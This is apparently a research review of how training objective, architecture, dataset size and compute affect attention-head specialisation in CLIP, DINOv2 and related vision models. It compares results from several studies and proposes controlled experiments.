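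Even a clear difference between these models could not be attributed to size alone, because the ViT-L/14 also divides images into smaller patches than either Base model and needs about four times as much computation per image as a ViT-B/16. Patch size could matter by itself. The two OpenAI Base models have the same number of layers and heads, but the ViT-B/16, which uses smaller patches, has ten top-scoring heads and the ViT-B/32 has eight, though this difference is also well within what chance could produce.

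## Training objective and architecture as rival explanations

The six models in the CCS comparison are all vision transformers trained to match images with captions, so comparing them can't show whether specialised heads require contrastive training or develop in any large vision transformer. If heads also specialise in models that never see a caption, the content of the captions can't be the main cause.

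### Head dimensionality under five training recipes

*ResiDual Transformer Alignment with Spectral Decomposition* describes CLIP heads by their principal components and also compares five Large vision transformers. Two are CLIP models, from OpenAI and OpenCLIP. BLIP also learns from captions, but it combines a contrastive loss with other tasks, such as writing captions. DINOv2 learns from images alone, by training a student network to match the output of a teacher network given a different crop of the same image. The fifth is a supervised ViT trained to predict class labels.

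Basile and colleagues ran each model on 80,000 ImageNet images and estimated how many dimensions each head's outputs occupy. Their linear estimate is the number of principal components needed to explain 99% of the variance, which can't exceed the head's width of 64. Their nonlinear estimate, TwoNN, also works when the outputs lie on a curved surface. It uses the ratio μ between a point's distances to its second-nearest and nearest neighbours. In d dimensions,

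$$P(\mu > x) = x^{-d}$$

The median ratio is therefore 1.41 in two dimensions but only 1.04 in twenty. The table shows averages over the 16 heads in a layer.

| Model | Linear estimate, first / last layer | Nonlinear estimate, first / highest / last layer | Variance along the first component, first / last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP | 33.4 / 60.2 | 20.2 / 30.5 / 19.1 | 50% / 9% |
| OpenAI CLIP | 42.4 / 60.4 | 22.5 / 31.2 / 20.3 | 39% / 9% |
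| BLIP | 11.8 / 50.1 | 13.5 / 25.1 / 15.1 | 66% / 14% |
| DINOv2 | 11.8 / 62.6 | 11.5 / 27.4 / 14.6 | 59% / 8% |
| Supervised ViT | 15.0 / 61.6 | 13.1 / 34.5 / 24.2 | 56% / 11% |

In all five models, including DINOv2, which learned without text, the nonlinear estimate of dimensionality rises towards the middle layers and then falls, so this pattern doesn't depend on captions. The estimate is only indirect evidence of specialisation, because a head that mixes two unrelated properties could easily have fewer dimensions than one devoted to colour. DINOv2 has the lowest value of the five in the last layer, but this doesn't show that its late heads are the most specialised.

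The two CLIP models have similar values in the last layer, 19.1 and 20.3 dimensions, and their Base versions have 20.4 and 20.7. Changing the web dataset or the model size hardly affects this measure, while changing the whole training recipe shifts it by up to ten dimensions. This suggests that the objective matters more than the choice between OpenAI's data and LAION's, although the recipes also differ in their training images.

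The choice of test images matters too. The differences between objectives seen on ImageNet nearly disappear on photographs of traffic signs, where the last-layer estimates for the two CLIP models, DINOv2 and the supervised ViT all lie between 10.7 and 11.4.

Basile and colleagues also used their comparison of heads across 14 image sets to check whether the models agree about which sets resemble ImageNet. The correlations between models range from 0.91 to almost 1, with 0.99 for DINOv2 and OpenCLIP. This agreement is weaker evidence about heads than it looks, because the numbers are averages over all heads and one of the sets is random noise. Almost any network might treat landscapes as more like ImageNet than handwritten digits are, so an untrained network would be a useful baseline.

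### Selecting heads without text

The test that kept only 19 of a model's 384 heads can also be run on image-only models. These models have no text vectors for the classes, so Basile and colleagues represented each class by a prototype, the average output for its labelled training images. The model assigns a new image to the class with the most similar prototype.

| Average accuracy on ten datasets | Full model | 19 selected heads | 19 random heads | One learned weight per head |
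|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.33 | 0.84 |
| OpenAI CLIP | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.80 |
| BLIP | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.76 |
| DINOv2 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.23 | 0.80 |
| Supervised ViT | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.76 |

The selected heads in this table are the ones that classified labelled images best on their own. They preserve nearly all of every model's accuracy, while randomly chosen heads lose about half of it or more. A model can therefore concentrate the information for a task in a few heads without being trained on captions.

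The selected heads match or beat the full model in the three image-text models but fall two points short in the other two. That difference is too small to support the idea that captions play a special role, especially as the tests differ. Prototypes are averages of the model's own full output, so they favour heads that resemble that output.

The last column shows gains of 11 to 18 points when each head gets its own learned weight. Some of this gain would probably occur even if the heads were arbitrary mixtures, because the method fits hundreds of weights to labelled images. Basile and colleagues could test this by combining the heads' outputs into the same number of random mixtures and learning a weight for each.

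### Putting words to image-only heads

None of these measures shows what a DINOv2 head tracks, and TextSpan can't describe it because DINOv2 has no text encoder. Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024) address this in *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*. As Basile and colleagues explain, the method estimates a transformation that aligns the two models' spaces and scores how relevant each component is to a given property.

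The simplest transformation of this kind is a matrix A that predicts CLIP's image vectors from those of the image-only model. With f(x) for the image-only model's vector and g(x) for CLIP's, least squares chooses the A that minimises

$$\sum_k \lVert A f(x_k) - g(x_k) \rVert^2$$

A head's direct contribution c then becomes Ac, which lies in CLIP's space and can be compared with texts.

This step may attribute CLIP's concepts to image-only heads. Suppose an image-only head responds to the amount of blue in a picture, while CLIP represents beaches but not blue. If the two properties have a correlation of 0.6 in the images used to fit A, and both are scaled to a variance of 1, least squares maps one unit of blue to 0.6 units of "beach". The head would then be labeled "beach", although it responds just as strongly to a blue car. If the head instead tracked something that CLIP's vectors can't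 reflect at all, A would map its output to almost nothing.

A count based on such labels would therefore partly measure how similar the image-only model is to CLIP. Fitting the map A to two CLIP models trained on different data would show whether the labels depend on the target. Fitting it from an untrained image encoder would show how many labels the fitting procedure can produce by itself. Scoring heads against labelled photographs avoids this problem because it needs no map.

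### Rewarding heads for looking at different places

Changing the objective while keeping the images the same tests its effect more directly. Nozawa, Lin and Ng (2026) did this with DINOv2 in *Training Vision Transformers to Focus*, training a ViT-L/16 on ImageNet for 500,000 steps with and without two extra losses.

Both losses use a random box in the image. For the inside-focus loss, the teacher receives only the contents of the box. The student receives the whole image but uses only the five of its 16 last-layer heads that attend most to the box, and learns to match the teacher. For the outside-focus loss, the teacher receives the image with the box hidden, and the student uses the heads that attend most to the rest of the image. Each new loss has a weight of 0.05, and the weight of the original student-teacher loss falls from 1 to 0.9.

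Nozawa and colleagues measured how widely each head spreads its attention, using entropy on a scale where 1 means perfectly even. The average fell from 0.884 to 0.749. For an image of 196 patches, this is like spreading attention evenly over 52 patches instead of 106. The entropy of the attention averaged over all heads barely changed (0.927 to 0.917), so together the heads still covered most of the image.

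When Nozawa and colleagues added new losses to DINOv2, the heads became more specialised without any new data. Compute also increased, since training took 130 hours instead of 70, but the new losses directly reward the behaviour that appeared. The added specialisation is spatial, though, and a head that usually attends to the left side of a picture doesn't track a concept such as colour or animals. Nozawa and colleagues say that ordinary DINOv2 heads already specialise by content and that the new losses add spatial specialisation.

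More specialised heads don't necessarily make a better model overall. The attention maps became better at separating objects from backgrounds, but accuracy on ImageNet, measured by comparing each image with its nearest neighbours, fell from 81.7% to 80.3%.

### Sparse outputs in contrastive training

*Sparse CLIP* (Qin, Venhoff and colleagues, 2026) keeps contrastive training but changes the vectors that the loss compares. The researchers widened the final linear map of a ViT-L/14 from 768 to 55,296 outputs and set all negative outputs to zero (ReLU). In the resulting model, fewer than 1% of outputs are active at a time.

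ReLU can give individual outputs a meaning that they lack in ordinary CLIP. The ordinary loss depends only on dot products, which don't change when all image and text vectors rotate together. For example, rotating (1, 0) and (0, 1) by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), and their dot product is still 0. The loss therefore does not favor aligning a concept with a single output. ReLU changes the −0.71 to 0, which raises the dot product to 0.5, so the choice of axes matters.

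Qin and colleagues measured how clear their model's outputs are by averaging the similarity, in OpenAI's CLIP, of images that activate the same output. The score was 0.542 on a sample of web images, against a dataset baseline of 0.422. Two sparse autoencoders, which split a finished model's vectors into features, scored 0.509 and 0.450. Qin and colleagues' model had a zero-shot accuracy of 77.1% on ImageNet, compared with 78.0% for a dense ViT-L/14, but its average over six classification sets was slightly higher (75.6% against 75.1%).

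The clarity scores compare the sparse model with autoencoders for other models, so they don't isolate the effect of the new training. Smaller runs provide a better control for sparsity. Qin and colleagues trained ViT-B/32 models on the same 15 million pairs, varying the output width and whether the model used ReLU. Widening the output made the vectors sparser and the model more accurate when it used ReLU, but without ReLU every output stayed active at every width. The wider layer also adds parameters, about 14% in the ViT-L/14's image encoder, and Qin and colleagues don't determine how much of the performance comes from them.

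These results are about output features rather than attention heads. ReLU also complicates the analysis of heads because it acts after their contributions are added. If two heads contribute 2 and −3 to an output, ReLU turns their sum of −1 into 0, so the first head has no effect on that output unless the second one changes. Researchers could still describe each head's contribution before ReLU, but that alone would no longer tell them the head's effect on the output.

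In the sparse model, most outputs already responded to both images and words after 1% of training. One of them later shifted from "goatee" to "Ryan Gosling" and then to "David Beckham". If heads behave similarly, the number with a clear role could stay constant while the roles themselves change.

### Full and chunked attention

Architecture can change specialisation even when the data and the objective stay the same. *Semantic Head Specialization Guides Hybrid ViT Attention for Multimodal LLMs* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares two vision transformers trained from scratch. In one, every token could attend to the whole image, while in the other, 28 of the 32 layers restricted attention to separate chunks of 64 tokens. Each was trained jointly with a small language model that answers questions about images, so the training wasn't contrastive.

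He and colleagues tested whether each head distinguishes objects from background. For each image, they calculated the probability that a random object patch receives more attention from the head than a random background patch, which is known as the AUROC. The head's score is

$$\text{SHS}_h = \max(\text{AUROC}_h,\; 1-\text{AUROC}_h)$$

A score of 0.5 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation in either direction. The average over images, layers and heads was 0.606 with full attention and 0.577 with chunks. Replacing the chunks with overlapping windows raised the average to 0.588, and arranging the patches row by row raised it to 0.600.

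The differences are small, and each design had only one training run. The row-by-row model's score also rose from 0.586 to 0.600 between steps 6,000 and 8,000, an increase equal to half the gap between full and chunked attention. But full attention was ahead by at least 0.028 at all five checkpoints, so a brief fluctuation doesn't explain its lead.

The measure is limited as a test of stable roles because it takes the maximum separately for each image. A head with an AUROC of 0.7 on one image and 0.3 on the next scores 0.7 on both, although its preference has reversed. He and colleagues report, however, that heads keep their preferences across images. The plain AUROC, which doesn't have this problem, was also higher in the middle layers with full attention (0.574 against 0.534).

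They also scored 16 released models. The 11 with full attention scored from 0.610 to 0.648, and the five with chunked attention from 0.584 to 0.586. The scores of the two groups don't overlap, but four of the five chunked models are versions of Qwen2.5-VL with the same image encoder, and the fifth has an encoder of the same size, so the five are closer to one or two independent examples than to five.

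The full-attention models include SigLIP2, which learns by matching images with text, and two image-only models, DINOv2 and DINOv3. SigLIP2 scored 0.638, DINOv2 0.626 and DINOv3 0.642. Heads can therefore separate objects from background about as well without captions. This is a single broad distinction based on where heads attend, so it doesn't show that image-only models have heads for seasons or letters.

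The distinction is also a weak guide to which heads matter most. He and colleagues found that removing the eight heads with the highest AUROC from the full-attention model lowered average performance by 1.25 points, while removing the eight with the lowest lowered it by 1.07. A very low AUROC indicates a background head, so the second group may be just as specialised as the first. Removing all 16 lowered the score on a text-reading test by 16.7 points, much more than the average drop for each group would suggest.

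### CLIP models based on convolutions

OpenAI also trained CLIP models with a ResNet, a convolutional network, as the image encoder. These have attention heads only in the final layer, which pools information from the image. Bu and Gandelsman (2025), in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, split the output further, into one contribution for each pair of a neuron and a head. With $z_{i,n}$ for the activation of neuron n at position i, the contribution through head h is

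$$r^{n,h} = \Big(\sum_i a_i^h z_{i,n}\Big)\, w^{n,h}$$

where $a_i^h$ is the head's attention weight and $w^{n,h}$ is a fixed vector of learned weights.

Bu and Gandelsman found that a single direction can describe each pair without lowering accuracy from the original 70.7%. This follows from the formula, because only the number in brackets changes from one image to the next. Their finding that few pairs matter much is more informative. Replacing 80% of the pairs with their averages lowered ImageNet accuracy by only about 5%.

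A neuron-head pair can be more specific than either the neuron or the head alone. One neuron responds to butterflies, and its combination with head 21 responds most strongly to butterflies on clothing. TextSpan's first words for head 21 alone are "slr", "vantage" and "jetta", which have no obvious theme. Bu and Gandelsman argue that a small number of heads must each handle many concepts. Even the pairs often respond to several unrelated things.

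These examples suggest that contrastive training doesn't always produce heads with clear roles and that the surrounding architecture matters. But the comparison with the TextSpan catalogue for ViT-L/14 isn't controlled. That model was trained on LAION-2B rather than OpenAI's data, and the catalogue's description pool contained phrases about images, whereas Bu and Gandelsman used 30,000 common English words. A single word can't express "a photo taken in winter", so part of the difference may come from the pool. Bu and Gandelsman also show only three of the heads.

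### An earlier human study of scale

Before most of this work on heads, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) asked whether scale makes the parts of a vision model easier to understand. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, they tested nine models with human participants. The models ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million, and their training sets from about one million images to 400 million image-text pairs.

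Zimmermann and colleagues drew 84 units at random from each model. Participants saw nine images that activate a unit strongly and nine that activate it weakly, then chose which of two new images activates it more. Guessing would be right half the time. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers, with 30 people judging each unit.

With natural photographs as examples, people were right about 80% of the time for every model. Most differences between models weren't statistically significant, and the newer ViT and ConvNeXt did worse than GoogLeNet. Zimmermann and colleagues conclude that neither larger models nor larger datasets made units easier to interpret. The 80% comes from an easy version of the task, which used new images from the extremes of a unit's activation range. Performance dropped sharply when the researchers made the task harder.

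The study could have missed small effects, such as a modest benefit of more data. If scores vary between units with a standard deviation of 15 points, the difference between two models with 84 units each has a margin of error of about 4.5 points.

The result also doesn't transfer directly to heads. Researchers can rank images by a unit's output because it is a single number, but a head outputs a vector. In the vision transformers, the units came from the feed-forward layers, not the attention heads. The task requires no words, so the score is closer to a measure of specialisation than of concept alignment.

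The study compares an ordinary ResNet-50 with a CLIP ResNet-50 and an ordinary ViT-B with a CLIP ViT-B. In both pairs, the CLIP model had more data and a different objective, which limits what the comparisons show about training data. If more data helped and contrastive training hurt, the two effects could have cancelled out.

### What each comparison changes

| Comparison | Objective | Architecture | Training data | Other differences |
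|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five Large models, Basile and colleagues | Changes | Similar | Changes | Compute |
| DINOv2 with and without focusing losses, Nozawa and colleagues | Changes | Same | Same | 86% more training time |
| Small sparse and dense CLIP models, Qin and colleagues | Same loss, new constraint | Output layer changes | Same | Number of parameters |
| Full and chunked attention, He and colleagues | Same | Changes | Same | Attention compute |
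| ResNet CLIP and the ViT-L/14 catalogue | Same | Changes | Changes | Description pool |
| Ordinary and CLIP models, Zimmermann and colleagues | Changes | Similar | Changes | Compute |

Only the DINOv2 experiment changes the loss while keeping the architecture and data the same, and neither of its versions uses captions. A direct test of contrastive training would use the same vision transformer architecture and image-text pairs in every run. One run would match images with captions, and another would use DINOv2's loss on the same images without the captions. A third could apply the contrastive loss to two crops of the same image, which would separate the effect of the loss from that of the text. Each setup would need equal compute and several runs. Researchers could then use labelled photographs to find which heads track colour, place or letters under all three setups.

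## Training runs that vary data and compute separately

To isolate the effect of training data, researchers have to train contrastive models that share a loss and an architecture and differ only in their image-text pairs. But a larger dataset usually also comes with longer training, fewer repeats of each pair and a different filter, and each of these could affect attention heads by itself.

### What changes along with dataset size

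Let U be the number of unique pairs, S the samples seen and R the average number of passes. Let P be the number of candidate pairs collected and f the share that the filter keeps. Then

$$S = U \times R, \qquad U = P \times f$$

Doubling U therefore means doubling S, halving R or some mix of the two. Teams with larger datasets tend to train for longer, but not proportionally longer, so both S and R change. A team that wants more pairs also has to collect more candidates or loosen its filter. The table lists the main ways these changes can affect the heads.

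| Path | How it could matter |
|---|---|
| More unique pairs → more examples of rare subjects → heads | A head might track handwriting only if the data contain enough of it |
| More unique pairs → fewer repeats → heads | A model that rarely sees a pair twice gains less from memorising it |
| More samples seen → more weight updates → heads | Heads might keep separating their roles as training continues, whatever the data |
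| Different filter → different images and captions → heads | Captions that name colours or places give the model a reason to represent them |
| Different captions → different text encoder → measured scores | TextSpan might describe an unchanged head more clearly |

No set of training runs can fully separate the first two paths by varying only U and S. Suppose a measure of the heads, y, depends on the logarithms of all three quantities. Substituting R = S/U gives

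$$y = a\log U + b\log S + c\log R = (a-c)\log U + (b+c)\log S$$

A study can estimate only a − c and b + c, no matter how many combinations of U and S it includes. If repeats do harm, c is negative, so the apparent benefit of extra pairs includes the benefit of avoiding repeats. Separating these two benefits requires another kind of change, such as new captions for images the model has already seen.

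### Equal compute with different data, and the reverse

The LAION runs by Cherti and colleagues show that unique pairs and compute are easier to separate. The compute in this table is calculated from the 7.4 billion multiply-accumulate operations that their ViT-B/32 needs per sample.

| Unique pairs | Samples seen | Passes | Compute | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 million | 13 billion | 163 | 9.6 × 10¹⁹ | 56.5% |
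| 2.3 billion | 13 billion | 6 | 9.6 × 10¹⁹ | 62.5% |
| 2.3 billion | 3 billion | 1.3 | 2.2 × 10¹⁹ | 57.4% |
| 2.3 billion | 34 billion | 15 | 2.5 × 10²⁰ | 66.5% |

The two runs with 13 billion samples share a batch size and learning rate, and the one with 29 times as many unique pairs is 6 points more accurate. The three runs on 2.3 billion pairs differ in compute by up to a factor of 11, and the longest is 9 points more accurate than the shortest.

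Training for 13 billion samples on 80 million pairs gives almost the same accuracy as training for 3 billion samples on 2.3 billion pairs. Comparing the attention heads of these two models would show whether data and training length affect heads differently in models of similar accuracy.

### Caption quality and attention distance

The closest experiment on attention heads varied the quality of captions, not the number of pairs. Vasu, Pouransari and colleagues (2024), in *CLIP with Quality Captions*, trained a ViT-B/16 on three datasets and compared how far each head looks across the image. They measured this by attention distance. For patches at positions $p_i$, with $\alpha_{ij}$ for the attention that patch i pays to patch j, a head's attention distance on one image is

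$$d_h = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\alpha_{ij}\,\lVert p_i - p_j\rVert$$

If patches are 16 pixels wide, a head that splits each patch's attention equally between itself and a patch three columns away has a distance of 24 pixels. A head that spreads its attention evenly over a 224-pixel image has a distance of about 117 pixels. Vasu and colleagues averaged this measure over the ImageNet validation images.

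| Training set | Pairs | Captions | Attention distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALIGN (their reproduction) | 1.1 billion | Noisy web text | Less varied, especially in deeper layers |
| DataComp | 1.28 billion | Web text, filtered for fit with the image | More varied |
| DataCompDR | 1.28 billion | The same web text plus synthetic captions | More local, but still varied within a layer |

The runs used the same architecture, image resolution, optimiser and length of training. Each took 200,000 steps with 65,536 pairs per step, or about 13 billion samples, and made 10 to 12 passes over its dataset. The differences therefore can't come from longer training or a much larger dataset. Vasu and colleagues suggest that the similar distances in the ALIGN model's last layers indicate redundant heads and unused capacity.

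ALIGN and DataComp differ in their images as well as their captions, so comparing them doesn't isolate caption quality. DataComp and DataCompDR share their images, but training on DataCompDR adds a second contrastive loss for the synthetic captions and requires processing the extra text. The second loss could matter by itself, as extra losses did in the DINOv2 experiment by Nozawa and colleagues. On average over ImageNet, the heads of their ordinary model mostly attended to the centre of the image, while those of the model with extra losses tended to attend to different positions.

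The result is also based on one run per dataset and on plots of the distances. Vasu and colleagues don't report a measure of how varied the distances are, or how much they would vary between two runs on the same data.

Even a reliable difference in attention distance wouldn't show that heads track different concepts, because the measure leaves out the value-output matrix. Two heads that both track colour could have very different distances, and two heads with equal distances could pass on different information, such as colour in one and letters in the other.

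The measure also leaves out the class token, which has no position in the image. But the class token's attention produces a head's direct contribution to the image vector, which is what TextSpan describes. In the standard CLIP design, the information patches gather from one another in the last layer never reaches the image vector, so attention distances in that layer describe a computation that doesn't affect the model's output.

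*Matched-Learning-Rate Analysis of Attention Drift and Transfer Retention in Fine-Tuned CLIP* (2026) also treats attention maps cautiously, as descriptions of the encoder and not as stand-alone causal explanations of its decisions. By that standard, the caption experiment is evidence that training data can change how heads route information. It is still unknown whether training data changes the number of heads that track colour or location.

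A smaller set of runs in the same study compares captions more cleanly. Vasu and colleagues trained ViT-B/16 models on sets of 12 million images for about 0.4 billion samples. In CC-12M they replaced the original captions with rewritten ones, whereas in DataComp they added a second, synthetic caption. Replacing the captions raised a standard segmentation score only from 45.5 to 46.1, while adding captions raised it from 43.9 to 47.8. The rewriting models worked from the old captions without seeing the images, which may explain the smaller gain, but the extra loss could also account for part of the difference. Measuring attention distances in the two CC-12M models would help separate these explanations.

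### The OpenCLIP grid

The runs by Cherti and colleagues are the most useful existing ones for separating the effect of dataset size from that of training length. For each of three model sizes, they combined dataset sizes of 80 million, 400 million and 2.3 billion pairs with training lengths of 3, 13 and 34 billion samples seen. The table gives ImageNet accuracy for the ViT-L/14, with the approximate number of passes over the dataset in brackets.

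| Samples seen | 80 million pairs | 400 million pairs | 2.3 billion pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 61.1% (38) | 69.3% (7) | 68.9% (1.3) |
| 13 billion | 64.0% (163) | 73.1% (32) | 73.1% (6) |
| 34 billion | 64.8% (425) | 73.9% (84) | 75.2% (15) |

Runs in the same row use the same compute but differ in unique pairs and repeats, while runs in the same column use the same pairs but differ in compute and repeats. Some diagonal comparisons keep repeats roughly constant. For example, a run of 3 billion samples on the 400-million-pair set and a run of 13 billion samples on the largest set each make about six or seven passes over their data.

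The effect of dataset size on accuracy depends on training length. Eleven times more compute adds 3.7 points with 80 million pairs and 6.3 points with 2.3 billion. Going from 400 million to 2.3 billion pairs makes no difference when training on 13 billion samples, but adds 1.3 points at 34 billion. If heads behaved similarly, a study that compared datasets at only one training length could find or miss an effect depending on that length.

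The grid also keeps the filter nearly constant. The 80 million pairs are a subset of LAION-400M, which was collected separately from LAION-2B but by the same procedure. To check that the two are comparable, Cherti and colleagues trained a ViT-B/32 on a random 400 million pairs from LAION-2B. It reached 63.6%, compared with 63.4% for the same model trained on LAION-400M. Each training length has its own learning-rate schedule, so a run of 3 billion samples produces a finished model rather than an early snapshot of a longer run.

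The results for the Base models are harder to interpret because some runs differ in batch size and learning rate. At 13 billion samples, increasing the dataset from 400 million to 2.3 billion pairs lowered the ViT-B/32's accuracy from 63.2% to 62.5% but raised the ViT-B/16's from 67.0% to 68.1%. In both cases, the more accurate run had a batch about 2.6 times as large and twice the learning rate, which together add about half a point. After adjusting for this, the differences are about −0.2 and +0.6 points. These are hard to distinguish from chance, since two ViT-B/32 runs with identical settings differed by 0.4 points.

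The ViT-L/14 runs all have the same learning rate and nearly the same batch size, so they are the best runs for finding an effect on heads. The model in the bottom right of the table has almost the same accuracy (75.2%) as the LAION-trained ViT-L/14 in the TextSpan catalogue (75.25%), and the two may be the same checkpoint.

Whether OpenAI's models or the LAION-trained ones improve faster with compute depends on the task. In the curves fitted by Cherti and colleagues, a tenfold increase in compute cuts ImageNet error by about 31% for OpenAI's models and 22% for the LAION-trained ones. For finding the right image for a caption in MS COCO, the LAION-trained models improve more, with error falling by 17%, compared with 11% for OpenAI's. OpenAI's dataset is private, so nobody outside the company can vary it to test whether the data cause this difference. Either dataset could produce more concept-tracking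 heads, and ImageNet accuracy wouldn't show which one does.

### DataComp's fixed-compute scales

The OpenCLIP grid varies the amount of data while keeping the filter nearly the same. DataComp instead changes only the training pairs within each of its four scales. Three of the filters that Gadre and colleagues tested keep almost the same number of pairs, so comparing them separates the effect of which pairs are chosen from the effects of dataset size, repeats and compute.

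| Filter | Pairs kept (medium / large scale) | ImageNet accuracy | Retrieval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| English captions of sufficient length, with large enough images | 30 million / 298 million | 22.6% / 51.6% | 0.251 / 0.480 |
| English captions that contain an ImageNet class name | 31 million / 317 million | 25.5% / 56.1% | 0.249 / 0.352 |
| Images similar to those in ImageNet | 29 million / 293 million | 26.8% / 57.2% | 0.256 / 0.479 |

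Every model in the table made about four passes over its data. At the large scale, requiring a class name in the caption raised ImageNet accuracy by 4.5 points over the basic filter but lowered the retrieval score, which measures how well a model matches images with captions, by 0.128. The choice of image-caption pairs can therefore improve one ability and harm another when the amount of data is nearly constant. These models would be good for testing whether captions affect the roles of attention heads, since a caption that names an object may or may not mention its colour or surroundings.

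The random subsets in DataComp separate the effect of dataset size from that of filtering. Randomly dropping pairs from the pool had little effect on accuracy until only a small fraction remained, so the gains from filtering don't come simply from having fewer pairs.

Vasu and colleagues used a similar design over a wider range. They trained ViT-B/16 models on between 1.28 million and 1.28 billion pairs. Each run used about 1.3 billion samples, so the model went through the smallest set about a thousand times and the largest once. A model trained on 12.8 million pairs with synthetic captions added scored 44.2 on object detection, close to the 44.6 of a model trained on 128 million DataComp pairs without them. In these runs they measured only performance after fine-tuning, but the models have ordinary attention heads that researchers could examine.

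Comparing different DataComp scales is less informative, because the pool, the samples seen and sometimes the model change together. The ranking of filters is similar across scales, with rank correlations between 0.71 and 0.90, so small runs are a useful guide to accuracy in large ones. Nobody has checked whether small runs are also a useful guide to the attention heads in large ones.

### Mixing sources and varying diversity

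Madasu and colleagues' claim concerns diverse data as well as large datasets. Two controlled studies address diversity more directly, though both measured behaviour.

In *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) asked whether combining training data from different sources makes CLIP more robust, meaning it stays accurate on unusual images such as sketches. They compared six sources, including photographs from Flickr (YFCC), web images from LAION and stock photographs from Shutterstock. No source was best on every test. Models trained on Shutterstock did best on sketches, while those trained on RedCaps, a set of Reddit posts, did best on objects in unusual positions and surroundings.

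They then fixed the total at 15 million pairs and varied the shares of YFCC and LAION. Robustness moved smoothly from the level of one source to that of the other, so mixtures were less robust than the better source alone. Using all 30 million pairs from both sources gave the same relationship between ordinary accuracy and robustness as an equal mixture of 15 million. This design separates the effect of the mix of sources from that of the amount of data, and the results count against the idea that combining sources automatically combines their strengths.

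The study also shows why measuring robustness is a poor substitute for examining heads. Nguyen and colleagues averaged the predictions of two models, one trained on YFCC and the other on LAION, and found the same pattern of robustness as in a single model trained on both. The single model's heads could be quite different from those of either separate model, and this test would not reveal the difference.

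Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?*, studied datasets in which a few subjects are common and most are rare. They measured the correlation between how often a class appears in training and how accurately the model recognises it. A lower correlation means that rare classes are at less of a disadvantage.

They varied several properties of the data separately:

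- **Caption detail.** They gave the same images different captions, from a template with the class name to a full title, description and tags. More descriptive text raised accuracy and lowered the correlation.
- **Diversity.** They kept the dataset at 0.45 million images but relaxed the rule for how closely a caption must match the definition of its class. This admitted more varied images of each class, and the correlation fell.
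- **Size.** They drew random subsets of a set of 3.26 million images. Larger subsets gave higher accuracy and a lower correlation.

The diversity test is the closest to the missing comparison for attention heads, because it varies diversity without adding images. But it varies diversity within ImageNet classes, not the range of subjects, and changing the matching rule also changes how evenly the images are spread across classes. The caption test is cleaner in one respect than the comparison of DataComp with DataCompDR, because it changes the text for the same images without adding a second loss.

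Both studies used a ResNet-50 as the image encoder. Researchers could examine the heads in its final layer using Bu and Gandelsman's neuron-head pairs, but the results wouldn't apply directly to the late layers of a vision transformer. Repeating the runs with a ViT-B/16 would make the heads comparable with those in the TextSpan catalogue.

### Heads during training

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have scored the concept-tracking heads of CLIP models across controlled datasets or followed such heads through training. The six-model comparison by Madasu and colleagues covers only finished models that differ in several ways at once. *Attention Head Specialization* (Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová, 2026) found that heads for syntactic relations emerge in BERT as the dataset grows, but BERT learns from text alone.

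Research on other aspects of CLIP suggests that training length matters. *On the dynamic evolution of CLIP texture-shape bias* (2025) reports that CLIP relies on textures and local patterns early in training and more on shape later. The model's agreement with human ratings of image quality peaks early and then declines. If attention heads change in the same way, a briefly trained model might have many heads for texture and few for shape, whatever its dataset.

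Qin and colleagues inspected their sparse version of CLIP after 1%, 3%, 10%, 30% and 100% of training. One output first responded to red fruits and various creatures, then narrowed to rose hips, and finally detected dog roses. They don't settle whether such changes reflect new knowledge or noise. It would help to track the same outputs in a second run that starts from the same early checkpoint but uses the remaining data in a different order. They also note that developers of open models rarely release intermediate checkpoints, which limits this kind of work.

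In *Capsule Lens*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2026) tracked concepts across checkpoints geometrically. They collected a layer's outputs for images containing a labelled object, then fitted a cone around the average direction, with limits on vector length. Comparing cones from different checkpoints shows how far the concept has rotated or spread. They found broad changes throughout the network during CLIP training.

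This method describes a layer's whole output, so it can't assign a change to one head. The cones also separate visual concepts poorly. In a test where half the images contained the concept, about 55% of the images inside a ViT-B/32's cones contained it, compared with 53% for a ViT-L/14 and 50% expected by chance. A moving cone may therefore reflect general changes in the layer more than a change in how the model represents that object.

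Checkpoints from a single run wouldn't separate the effects of data and compute. During the first pass over a dataset, every sample is a new image-text pair, so data and compute increase together, and either could explain a head that appears during that pass. Researchers would need to compare checkpoints from runs on datasets of different sizes, at equal numbers of samples seen and with matching learning-rate schedules.

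### Measuring heads in existing and new models

Much of this could start without new training, because Cherti and colleagues say they make all the models from their study public. The nine ViT-L/14 models in their grid have 576 late heads in total. Scoring these heads against labelled photographs would show whether the number that track colour, place or letters changes with data alone, with compute alone, or only when both increase.

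The grid could detect only a fairly large effect. Comparing 80 million with 2.3 billion pairs at all three training lengths gives 192 heads per group. If heads were independent, this would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 25% to 38% in the share of concept-tracking heads. The gap between the two ViT-L/14 models in the six-model comparison was only 8 percentage points. The two ViT-B/32 runs with identical settings would give a first estimate of how much the number of concept-tracking heads varies by chance, if both sets of weights were released.

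Wen and colleagues compare public models trained on MetaCLIP-400M and MetaCLIP-2.5B, two datasets whose makers balanced the concepts during collection. If the training lengths match, this comparison could show whether any effect of dataset size also appears outside LAION.

Detecting smaller effects would require new runs, and the computing time depends on their scale. *Improving Multimodal Datasets with Image Captioning* (2023) reports that one DataComp run takes 4 hours on an A100 graphics processor at small scale, 40 at medium and 960 at large. Training 15 models on each of two datasets would take 1,200 hours at medium scale or 28,800 at large. A single run at DataComp's largest scale, beyond these three, took Gadre and colleagues about 41,500 hours.

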